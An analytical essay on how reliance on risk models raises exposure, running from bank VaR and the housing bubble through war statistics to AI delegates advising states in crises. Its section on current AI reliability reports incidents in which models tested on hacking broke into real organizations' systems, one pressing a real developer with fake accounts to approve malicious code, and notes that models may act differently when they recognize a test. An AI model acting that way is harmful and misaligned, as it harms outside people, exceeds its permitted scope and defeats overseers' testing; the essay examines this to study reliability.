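Bankers who privately expected a housing crash had good reason not to buy more housing for themselves. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used this to test what people in the mortgage business believed. From the registration list for the industry's main conference in early 2006, they sampled 400 mid-level managers who issued or invested in mortgage securities. They used public records to compare these managers' home purchases and sales with those of 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate.

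Managers who knew that a crash was coming should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least not bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones. But in 2005 the managers made 12.1 such purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for already owning several homes, the managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 people than the analysts and 3.7 more than the lawyers, though the difference from the lawyers could be due to chance. The gap between managers and analysts was larger in Southern California, where the boom and crash were more extreme, than in New York.

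The managers' timing also cost them money. Cheng and colleagues calculated how each person's homes and an assumed cash account would have performed from 2000 to 2010. The managers' return was 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts', and 2.7 points of the gap came from when and where they bought and sold. Managers who sold mortgage securities, who might have been expected to know best what was in them, did 6 points worse in their trading than managers who bought them.

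The managers may have bought some homes because they were earning more, whatever they believed about house prices. Among home buyers, the managers' average income rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the analysts. But Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers bought cautiously relative to their income, as they might have if they had expected the good years to end. The managers could also have bet against housing in ways that property records do not show.

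This is good evidence that most of these managers did not expect a general housing crash, but not that they believed in the copula or any other model. Someone who is sure that house prices will keep rising has little reason to check how a model treats correlated defaults. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, so their purchases are weak evidence of how they judged subprime loans.

### An accurate loss forecast and an optimistic probability

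Analysts at the banks did work out what a crash would do. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, reproduce a forecast that Lehman Brothers published in August 2005 for a pool of new subprime loans:

| Scenario | Annual change in house prices | Predicted loss on the pool | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three favorable scenarios | +5% to +11% | 1% to 6% | 80% |
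| "Pessimistic" | 0% | 11.1% | 15% |
| "Meltdown" | −5% | 17.1% | 5% |

House prices then fell by more than the meltdown scenario assumed. By 2012, analysts expected losses of about 22% on similar loans, which fits the relationship between house prices and losses in Lehman's forecast. So Lehman's analysts knew fairly well how much investors would lose if prices fell, but they made a mistake in the last column. House prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004, so even the least favorable of the top three scenarios was optimistic.

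With these probabilities, the average loss on the pool is between 3.3% and 7.3%. Only the meltdown scenario threatened any AAA tranche, so an investor who accepted its 5% probability could understand the whole forecast and still buy AAA debt. The loss estimates came from data on the performance of earlier loans, but the probabilities reflected the analysts' confidence in the housing market, so a better model of mortgage losses would have made little difference.

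Lehman sold mortgage securities, so its published probabilities may have been closer to advertising than to sincere belief. Foote and colleagues reply that insiders lost the most. Of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008, six owned companies that made subprime loans. John Paulson, the hedge fund manager who gained the most, made $15 billion and had no previous experience with mortgages.

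The losses of whole institutions are weak evidence, though, because they fall mainly on shareholders, while the employees who arranged the deals may already have received their bonuses. Foote and colleagues also give a better example from Bear Stearns, whose executives had invested heavily in two of the bank's own hedge funds. The funds reported enormous losses on subprime securities in 2007, so these executives lost their own money, as did the managers who bought second homes.

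Cheng and colleagues point out that bad incentives can distort beliefs, although Foote and colleagues present distorted beliefs as an alternative to bad incentives. A manager whose bonus depends on the mortgage business has a reason to believe that the chance of disaster is only 5%. Neither the home purchases nor the Lehman forecast shows whether a mistake was honest or convenient, and the person who made it may not know.

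### Lower estimates where they saved capital

Banks' risk estimates for regulators allow a more direct test of whether banks used their models strategically, because a low estimate reduces the capital a bank needs. From 2007, the Basel II rules let banks calculate the capital required for a loan from their own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied how these rules worked in Germany, using the central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million.

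Only 45 of 1,603 German banks adopted the new method, most of them very large. They had to move their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, the same bank estimated default probabilities both for loans whose capital requirements depended on its estimates and for loans whose requirements did not.

Some companies borrowed from two of these banks, and the estimated default risk affected the capital requirement for only one of the two loans. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a loan to a typical borrower, this reduced the bank's capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

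The wider loan records show the same pattern. From 2008 to 2012, loans under the new method had an average estimated default probability of 1.8%, compared with 2.6% for the other loans at the same banks, yet they defaulted more often. Their interest rates, which Behn and colleagues had to infer from repayments for a much smaller sample, were also higher, averaging 8.8% compared with 7.9%. The banks seem to have charged customers for risk that their official estimates left out. If they had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new method, an increase of 76%.

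Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new method, its estimated default probability did not change significantly. But in 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Selection may explain this. Once a low estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold, the bank has a reason to lend to borrowers who look safer in the model than they are. This can happen without anyone altering an estimate, and it would be the same mechanism that Jorion described at Long-Term Capital Management.

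The banks that adopted the method also increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a model's official standing can increase exposure. Whether anybody trusted the model is less clear, since cheaper capital would have encouraged lending anyway.

Value-at-risk allows a sharper test of accuracy, because a bank can compare each estimate with the next day's result. At 99% confidence, a bank should lose more than its VaR on about 0.63 days per quarter. If the bank takes more risk, its reported VaR should rise, but its losses should not exceed VaR more often. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) therefore treats extra breaches as a sign that a bank has reported too little risk. It uses 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013.

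When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter. But the result could also have an innocent explanation. The banks least prepared for the crisis may have lost capital and had bad models at the same time.

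To deal with this, Begley and colleagues looked at a threshold in the Basel rules. A bank with five breaches in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital multiplier than a bank with four. A bank with four therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Some of this difference could arise because banks with more breaches probably have worse models, but it's hard to see why model quality would drop so sharply between four breaches and five.

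Banks have wide discretion to report a lower value at risk (VaR) without lying. Begley and colleagues found that reported VaR responded less to past market volatility when a bank was short of equity, which suggests that banks used their discretion in estimating volatility. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods for calculating VaR.

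However, from 2002 to 2006 the banks in Begley and colleagues' sample had only 0.09 breaches per quarter, about a seventh of the expected number, so their VaR was too high on average during the boom. Breaches rose to 1.52 per quarter from 2007 to 2009, when capital was scarce. Strategic under-reporting of VaR may therefore help explain why some banks did not reduce their risk sooner once the crisis had begun, but it does not explain why they took the risk in the first place.

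### What better-informed users would change

The second of the four claims, that people used a model's reliability to justify larger exposure, therefore needs a weaker form. People in an organization can use a model to justify risk even if its expert users doubt it, as long as accountants, risk controllers or regulators accept its results. Sincere optimism was also common, but the best evidence for it concerns house prices, not models.

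One obvious safeguard, making sure that officials understand the weaknesses of the AI delegates they use, may not be enough. The copula's modellers understood its weaknesses as well as anyone, and most of them kept using it because they would have lost trades, bonuses or their colleagues' cooperation if they had refused. The partners of Long-Term Capital Management could act on their doubts by adding safety margins, because they owned much of the fund and made the decisions themselves. An official who doubts a delegate's assessment of a rival state may be in the modellers' position, particularly if the government's procedures treat that assessment as enough to justify a military deployment.

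Governments do not pay officials a share of an AI delegate's expected benefits on the day it is deployed, so they have no exact equivalent of the Day 1 P&L incentive. But a minister can claim credit for a firm stand long before its harms are known, and an official who followed an approved assessment has a defense if things go wrong. People with informed doubts about the delegate would restrain such a government only if they could stop or shrink the deployment.

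## Why a good record says little about rare failures

An official who doubts an AI delegate has to argue against its record, which may be excellent. Suppose a delegate has assessed a rival state's military movements 200 times without a serious mistake. Its observed failure rate is zero, but a delegate that makes a serious mistake in one of every 300 assessments, on average, has about an even chance of producing the same record.

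### Counting failures that have not happened

If a delegate fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%. The solution is very close to

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Two hundred successes therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4,700. The true rate may be much lower than 3/n, but the record alone can't show that.

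The trade described earlier, which earns $1 in 99 months out of 100 and loses $150 in the other, has a 55% chance of going five years without a loss. To show that such a trade fails in fewer than 1% of months, an investor would need 25 years of results with no losses.

The rule also limits how quickly a record can justify higher stakes. If a failure causes a loss of L, n trials without a failure put an upper bound of 3L/n on the expected loss per trial. When the record grows from 200 successes to 400, L can double without raising the bound. If a leader instead raises the stakes tenfold, the bound becomes five times as high as it was at 200.

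All of this assumes that the trials took place under the conditions that matter. Suppose 198 of the 200 assessments were made in ordinary times and two during a crisis. Those two successes are compatible with a failure rate in crises as high as 78%.

### Backtesting a value-at-risk model

Banks have many more trials than governments because they can check their value-at-risk (VaR) against each day's results, a process called backtesting. Losses should exceed an accurate 99% VaR on about 2.5 days out of 250. The Basel penalty starts at five breaches.

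Suppose the model's 99% VaR is really a 98% VaR, so that losses exceed it twice as often as they should. The expected number of breaches is then five, but the bank still has a 44% chance of four or fewer. An accurate model has an 11% chance of five or more. A stricter threshold would catch more inaccurate models but also reject more accurate ones.

Four years of data make the test much more reliable. If a model passes with 15 or fewer breaches in 1,000 days, the bad model passes about 15% of the time and the accurate one fails about 5% of the time. But over four years the bank will have changed its holdings and perhaps the model. These figures also apply only to losses that should occur on one day in 100. An equally good test for losses that should occur on one day in 1,000 would take 40 years.

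*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) examined the daily records of six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. The models were too cautious, judging by the number of breaches. Each bank should have had about five breaches, but only one had more than three, and another had none. At four of the banks, the average VaR ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss it was supposed to estimate. Some of this caution was accidental, because the banks' results included fee income and their VaR did not.

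However, almost all the breaches came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted and Long-Term Capital Management nearly did. They were also large. At two banks, the average breach exceeded the VaR by more than two standard deviations of daily results. If daily results were normally distributed, a loss would exceed a 99% VaR by even one standard deviation only 0.04% of the time.

A test that only counts breaches misses both problems. Berkowitz and O'Brien applied the standard one, and it rejected two banks' models, both for having too few breaches. They also forecast each bank's VaR with a simple statistical model of its past profits and losses, using no information about its holdings. These VaRs were lower on average than the banks' own and had breaches on about 1% of days, as they should, but their largest breaches were about the same size. The banks had modelled thousands of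 separate market risks, but their estimates reacted too slowly when volatility changed.

Six banks and one crisis are a small sample, but *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) and Begley and colleagues both found the same pattern before and during the 2008 crisis. This supports the claim that the models were reliable in ordinary conditions. A supervisor who looked at the record just before either crisis would therefore have had little reason to worry.

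### When relying on a model changes the risk

A longer record helps only if the risk stays the same while the record grows. The risk often changes, because people behave differently once they start to rely on a model. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use the title term for shocks that the participants in a system generate and amplify themselves, as opposed to shocks from outside, such as a storm.

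Their main example is the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames in London. On its opening day in June 2000, it swayed so violently that some people had to cling to the rails, and it then stayed closed for more than 18 months. A person walking at a normal pace pushes slightly left and right, once a second in each direction. When a thousand people walk at random, these pushes should cancel out, and the chance that everyone walks in step is practically zero. But when a bridge moves, people all adjust their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. Their synchronized steps push the bridge further, so they adjust again. With enough people on the bridge, a gust of wind will sooner or later make them walk in step.

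In later tests, the engineers found that the bridge's movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on it, and then sharply when ten more joined. They could have run 3,000 reassuring trials with 150 people without seeing the sharp increase.

Danielsson and Shin compare someone using an ordinary risk model to a gambler studying a roulette wheel. The gambler can learn the odds from past spins because nobody's bets affect the ball. Markets are more like poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do.

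In the spiral of forced sales described earlier, suppose that each 1% fall in prices causes sales that lower prices by a further m percent. The total fall after a 1% shock is then 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m) percent. That is 1.25% if m is 0.2, 2% if m is 0.5, and 10% if m is 0.9. The value of m depends partly on how many investors use similar limits, so it can rise as a successful risk model spreads. If m has since risen, price data from the years when it was 0.2 will make the market look much safer than it is. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes this as an equilibrium in which the risk that traders perceive affects what they do, and what they do determines the actual risk.

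Before the stock market crash of October 1987, many fund managers used portfolio insurance, a rule that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. The rule works well for one small investor, but by 1987 formal programs of this kind covered about $100 billion, around 3% of the value of the market. Prices fell by about 10% between Wednesday, October 14 and Friday, October 16. The programs called for about $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold only about $4 billion, so they still had a lot to sell when the market opened on Monday. That day, the market had the largest one-day crash in its history. A backtest on older prices would probably have shown the rule working, because those prices did not include the effects of so many people using it.

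Before 1998, other investors copied Long-Term Capital Management's trades, which similarly made the fund's record outdated. A delegate's record against a rival state can also become outdated if the rival learns how the delegate judges it and changes its behavior.

### Whether decades without a world war show a lower risk

War between major powers is much rarer than a day of large losses at a bank, so its frequency is even harder to estimate from past cases. No war since 1945 has matched the scale of the two world wars, and scholars disagree about whether this "long peace" shows that the risk has fallen.

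*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests the idea on 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The sizes of the larger wars fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−1.53). Under this law, wars above a given death toll are only about 3.4 times as common as wars above ten times that toll. Long stretches of small wars are therefore normal, and one enormous war can greatly change the average death toll.

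Large wars, defined as the deadliest quarter, became less frequent after 1939:

| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

To see whether chance could explain this, Clauset simulated histories that kept the date of every war but drew its size at random from the sizes of all 95, so the chance that a war would be large never changed. Even so, 62% of the simulated histories contained a period of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so the long peace would not be unusual. In the same model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

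The 62% figure counts a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years, but people had reasons, including nuclear weapons, to expect a change specifically after 1945. At the average rate, one fixed period of 64 years would have 8.5 large wars, and a simple Poisson calculation puts the chance of five or fewer at about 15%. So few wars would therefore be more surprising than the 62% figure suggests, but still well within what chance can produce.

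Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record of 565 conflicts since the first century, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The largest conflicts are so much larger than the rest that standard methods suggest an infinite average number of casualties, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than are alive. They therefore transformed the casualty figures so that the upper limit, the world's population, moved to infinity, fitted the tail with the statistics of extreme events, and converted the result back. Their estimated average was at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars, because the record does not yet contain the worst wars that could happen. They also found no trend in the timing of large wars over the past 500 years.

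Ancient casualty figures are very unreliable. The usual estimate for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China is 13 million deaths, which could be ten times too high. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated their analysis with random values between the lowest and highest estimates, and with some conflicts removed, but the tail of the distribution hardly changed.

Their main opponent is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined and measures war deaths as a share of the world's population at the time. By that measure, a war that killed a million people in 1800 was much worse than one that kills a million today. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes war appear to decline, even if wars are as frequent and deadly as ever. Deaths per head is the right measure for a person's chance of dying in a war, but a government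 that wants to know how likely the next large war is should count wars.

Neither analysis shows that the risk has stayed the same. Clauset calculates that the long peace would have to continue for about another 100 years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck, or a few decades less if there were no large wars after 2003. A test that needs so much data would miss most real improvements, just as a year of backtesting misses many bad models. Five large wars in 64 years are about twice as likely if the rate had halved as if it had stayed at its average. The long peace is therefore weak evidence that the risk has fallen, and Cirillo goes a little too far in *Forecasting* (2020) when he writes that "a relative peace of a few decades means nothing statistically". But the evidence is much too weak to justify behaving as if the risk had gone.

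### Nuclear deterrence and near misses

No country has used nuclear weapons in a war in which more than one side had them. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* treats each of the 66 years since 1955 as a coin toss that came up tails, meaning no nuclear war. By the counting rule, 66 tails put the annual risk below about 4.4% but don't narrow it much further. The chance of 66 years without nuclear war would be 52% if the annual risk were 1%, and 94% if it were 0.1%. The record therefore fits both risks fairly well, although the first implies a nuclear war about once a century and the second about once in a thousand years.

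Hellman gets more information by asking how close the coin came to landing on heads. The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tire burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Until then, it seemed to be the safest airliner in the world. But Concorde's tires had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of these failures had punctured a fuel tank. The first two steps of the accident had happened repeatedly, and anyone who studied them could have seen the danger before the crash.

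The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 included several such steps. American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine to surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member, the captain ordered the torpedo armed before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests a chance of about 25% that the crew would have used the torpedo.

His overall estimate of the risk is about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. He excludes 10% because the world would then have been extremely lucky to survive this long. He excludes 0.1% because, at the rate of one major crisis in 66 years, there would be about 15 crises like the Cuban one in a thousand years, and at least one of them would probably lead to nuclear war.

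The weak point is the probability that a crisis leads to war. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. Across 15 crises, Kennedy's lower figure makes at least one nuclear war almost certain, while Bundy's gives a 14% chance and makes 0.1% a year plausible again. Near misses are better evidence than quiet years, but someone still has to judge how close each one came to war. Scouras's *Reflections*, the last chapter of the same study, concludes that no available method can settle the likelihood of nuclear use by itself.

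The risk was also spread very unevenly over time. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk since 1955, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. The banks' breaches were similarly concentrated in the autumn of 1998. A delegate that has advised a government for ten quiet years may never have worked in the conditions that carry most of the risk.

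### AI in a financial crisis

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, apply this reasoning to AI in banks and investment funds. They argue that AI does especially well when it has the rules or can learn them from data, and that this success leads users to depend on it without understanding its limits. When a crisis comes, the AI has very little relevant data to draw on, because a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43.

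Adding data from more countries is of limited help because crises differ in their details. Authorities usually act against the dangers they can see, so the next crisis tends to come from somewhere else. Banks also behave differently in a crisis. On perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 they try to maximize profit, and on the remaining day they try to survive. No dataset shows how they will behave on that day, and the banks themselves probably don't know. An AI system is therefore most likely to be wrong in a crisis, when its decisions matter most.

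When a shock arrives, the basic choice is to run or stay. If an AI system predicts that the shock will be temporary, it holds its assets or buys more, which supports prices and may stop the crisis. If it predicts a collapse, it should sell before everyone else, because the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI will speed up both responses, and that a run that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. By the time a central banker telephones the head of a bank to ask for restraint, the bank's AI may have already sold everything.

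A run is more likely when banks use similar systems. Only a few companies can build the most capable AI, and a few large vendors supply most financial data. Banks that rely on the same suppliers will tend to see the same opportunities and miss the same dangers. In a crisis, each bank can also predict more easily that the others are about to sell.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to reduce everyday volatility while making extreme events worse. This would be dangerous for a bank with a VaR limit, because lower volatility would allow it to take larger positions while the losses that VaR leaves out grew.

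These are predictions from economic theory. When the paper appeared, AI had not caused any notable financial crisis, and the paper's examples of machines making a crash worse come from older trading algorithms such as portfolio insurance. Under the same theory, AI could also calm most shocks. Crises would then be rarer, and people would have even less evidence about how AI behaves in one.

### How reliable current AI systems are

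AI systems make some mistakes often enough for ordinary tests to measure them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam, grouped into sets of four close variants. The five best models scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, and 96% to 98% on a single attempt. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all four variants.

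Small error rates add up over many decisions. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and a hundred in a row only 5% of the time. A government that consults a delegate every day should care more about its chance of getting through a long series of decisions without error than about its accuracy on a single one.

The scores are lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the errors were in visual perception, where giving models more time to reason helped much less than it did with text. The test shows that a model can do a task and still occasionally fail at it. But a few hundred questions can only measure failures that happen at least once in a few hundred cases, so they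 provide little evidence about a mistake that a model makes once in 100,000.

Some accidents in 2026 illustrate the problem of rare failures more closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems while being tested on their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

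The models responded differently. According to SecurityBrief, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached real systems and carried on, while Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the open internet but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that the system was real. The false instructions partly explain the failures. Anthropic points out that such tests often contain realistic details, so a model can't safely infer that a target is real from how it looks. But the company also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

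How rare these failures were depends on what one counts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, which sounds extremely safe.

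The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got a very different figure. It gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left the internet connected, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

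The two counts cover different models and different kinds of misconduct, so they cannot be compared precisely. Most of the difference probably comes from opportunity, since very few of the 481 million transcripts can have involved a model that was trying to break into something and had a real target within reach. A government that plans to put a delegate in a dangerous situation can learn more from 43 runs in a similar situation than from hundreds of millions of ordinary ones.

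### Testing delegates on simulated crises

One could object that AI, unlike a president or a bank, can go through thousands of crises before anyone relies on it. Researchers have already run simulated wars between language models. A government could quickly test a delegate on 3,000 simulated crises, and if the delegate never failed, the counting rule would put its failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

That figure would apply to crises like the simulated ones. Suppose that a share q of real crises are of a kind that the simulator never produces, and that the delegate fails in a fraction f of those. After n simulated crises without a failure, the upper bound on its overall failure rate is

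(1 − q) × 3/n + q × f

If q is 10% and f is 20%, the second term is 2%. More simulations shrink the first term, but the overall rate can't fall below 2%. The simulations can't help estimate q or f either, because both describe the crises nobody thought of.

A simulation also needs a model of how the other side reacts. Danielsson and Uthemann propose a partial solution for finance, in which a regulator's AI asks the banks' AI systems how they would respond to a shock, combines the answers, and asks again until the responses settle. This would capture some of the endogenous risk, because the same systems would act in a real crisis. But Danielsson and Uthemann accept that the scenarios would still be mostly backward-looking, and that banks would try to manipulate the results. A regulator can also compel banks to take part, whereas a government cannot expect a rival state to make its leaders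 or its AI delegate available for a test.

The hacking incidents add a problem specific to AI, since a model may behave differently if it believes it is in a test. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar exercises. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognizing that they were in a test. If the models recognized the tests, good results in a simulation are weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real crisis. A delegate could also make the opposite mistake and, after thousands of simulated wars, treat a real one as another exercise, just as Mythos 5 treated real computers as part of a test.

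Simulations are more useful for finding failures than for showing that there are none. Some of the steps between a crisis and a nuclear war have never happened, and Hellman suggests estimating them from war games that ended badly. Similarly, if a delegate escalates in one simulated crisis out of 3,000, its developers can study what led to that decision and look for the same early steps in its real work.

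## How a trusted AI delegate could raise the stakes a state accepts

Developers can make a delegate fail less often, but the harm from each failure depends on how much the state has at stake at the time. A more reliable delegate could therefore leave a state in more danger if the state accepts larger stakes in response. Comparing this with leverage requires one counterpart to a bank's assets and another to its equity.

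### Exposure and equity in a confrontation

Five kinds of decision increase what a state stands to lose if its delegate misjudges a rival:

- Public commitments, such as a promise to defend an island, make it more costly to back down.
- Forward deployments put forces where the rival can hit them and where a misread maneuver can start a fight.
- Higher alert levels let forces fire sooner, so there are fewer steps between a false alarm and a launch.
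- Pre-authorized responses let a commander or a machine act without asking the government.
- Short decision times give people little chance to notice a mistake.

Governments often knowingly accept this exposure in return for military advantages. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could act even if they lost contact with him. He knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command" (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, *Safety Not Guaranteed*). Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that delegating this authority early in a crisis makes unintended nuclear escalation more likely. AI can also shorten decision times directly. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the American, Chinese and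 Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to their command systems so that they can process more information faster in a crisis.

A state's equity is its capacity to survive a failure and correct it. This includes forces that would survive a surprise attack, a working hotline to the rival, analysts who can check the delegate's assessments, and enough political support for the leader to retreat. Leverage is exposure relative to this capacity. Nobody can put either in dollars, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But a state can become more leveraged without taking on any new commitment. A ministry that dismisses half its analysts because they rarely find a mistake raises the state's leverage, much as Long-Term Capital Management raised its own when it returned capital to investors and kept its positions.

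### An invented crisis

Suppose that two invented states, Arland and Bestria, both claim a strait. Arland's delegate has assessed 200 Bestrian military movements without a serious mistake.

In April, Bestria gathers warships near the strait. Arland's ministers fear a blockade, but the delegate judges that this is an exercise, so the prime minister publicly promises to escort merchant ships on request. The warships go home a week later. In June, the delegate predicts that Bestria will protest but not attack if Arland bases aircraft on an island 60 kilometers from the Bestrian coast. Arland sends the aircraft, and Bestria protests but does not attack.

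In August, Bestria puts its coastal missiles on higher alert. The delegate correctly describes this as defensive. Arland raises its own alert level as a precaution, confident that the delegate will notice if anything changes, and its missile crews can now fire in ten minutes instead of six hours. But Bestrian missiles could reach the island in about four minutes, before the cabinet could meet. The cabinet therefore allows the island's commander to fire back as soon as the delegate identifies an attack. Analysts used to spend two hours reviewing each of the delegate's assessments, which is now too slow to affect the decision, so the ministry moves most of them to other work.

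In October, Bestria tests a new type of missile, which flies past the island and out to sea. The delegate has no data on this type and classifies the launch as an attack. The commander destroys the launch site, killing 40 people.

In April, the same mistake would have led to an alarming briefing, which the analysts would probably have corrected by lunchtime. The delegate's mistakes could now do far more harm, though it was no less reliable than before. Its record justified each step, and some steps made the next one seem necessary. Nobody would have needed a four-minute response if there had been no aircraft on the island. The cabinet never had to decide whether to risk war over a single assessment. UBS's holding of mortgage securities grew in the same way, through approvals that each looked harmless.

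The record showed only how well the delegate judged Bestria's movements in ordinary times, when analysts were checking its work. By October, Arland was relying on it for a different task, recognizing within minutes an attack by a rival that Arland's own deployments had alarmed.

### A small model

Let x be the exposure that a state accepts when it acts on its delegate's assessment. More exposure brings more influence over the rival, but each addition brings less than the one before, so the model sets the benefit at B × ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. The state may also suffer a disaster that costs it C. The chance of this is qx, where q is the delegate's true failure rate. The state doesn't know q, so it uses an estimate, q′, and chooses x to maximize

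B ln x − q′Cx

A little more exposure adds B/x to the benefit and q′C to the expected loss. The state stops where the two are equal, which gives

x = B / (q′C)

The true expected loss is then

qxC = B × q/q′

If the estimate is correct, q/q′ is 1 and the expected loss is B, however good the delegate is. A state that learns its delegate fails half as often doubles its exposure, so its expected loss stays the same. Similarly, the VaR rule lets a bank double its assets when the measured risk per dollar halves.

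Suppose C is 100 times B, the state's old adviser failed 1% of the time, and its new delegate fails 0.5% of the time.

| True failure rate | State's estimate | Exposure | Chance of disaster | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 1% | B |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2 | 1% | B |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 10 | 5% | 5B |
| 0.5% | any, with exposure fixed at 1 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5B |

Doubling exposure isn't a mistake if the estimate is correct, because the state gains 0.69B in influence and its expected loss is the same as before. But its neighbors, who would also be harmed by the disaster, are no safer than they were with the old adviser.

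If the state believes the failure rate is 0.1%, its exposure rises tenfold and its expected loss fivefold. It gains 2.3B in influence but adds 4B to its expected loss, so it is worse off than with the old adviser, which failed twice as often. The state can underestimate the failure rate somewhat without ending up worse off, as long as its estimate stays above about 0.19%.

A state could easily become this overconfident. A delegate with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 37% chance of completing 200 assessments without a failure. Officials who see that perfect record may think 0.1% is a cautious estimate of the failure rate, but by the counting rule, 200 assessments are far too few to support it.

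### When exposure grows faster than reliability

The example depends heavily on the logarithm. If exposure is fixed, the same delegate halves the risk, whatever anyone believes about the delegate. In general, the expected loss rises if exposure grows by a larger factor than the true failure rate falls by.

How much exposure grows depends on how quickly the benefit of each added unit shrinks. Let η be the percentage by which the value of one more unit of exposure falls when exposure rises by 1%. For the logarithm, η is 1. If η is constant, the state's chosen exposure is proportional to (1/q′)^(1/η). A correctly judged improvement then lowers the expected loss if η is above 1 and raises it if η is below 1. Similarly, when a price halves, shoppers spend more in total only if they buy more than twice as much.

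The table shows what happens when the true failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, as multiples of the original values:

| Benefit curve | Exposure, correct estimate | Expected loss | Exposure, estimate of 0.1% | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| η = 1 (logarithm) | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| η = 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Exposure fixed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

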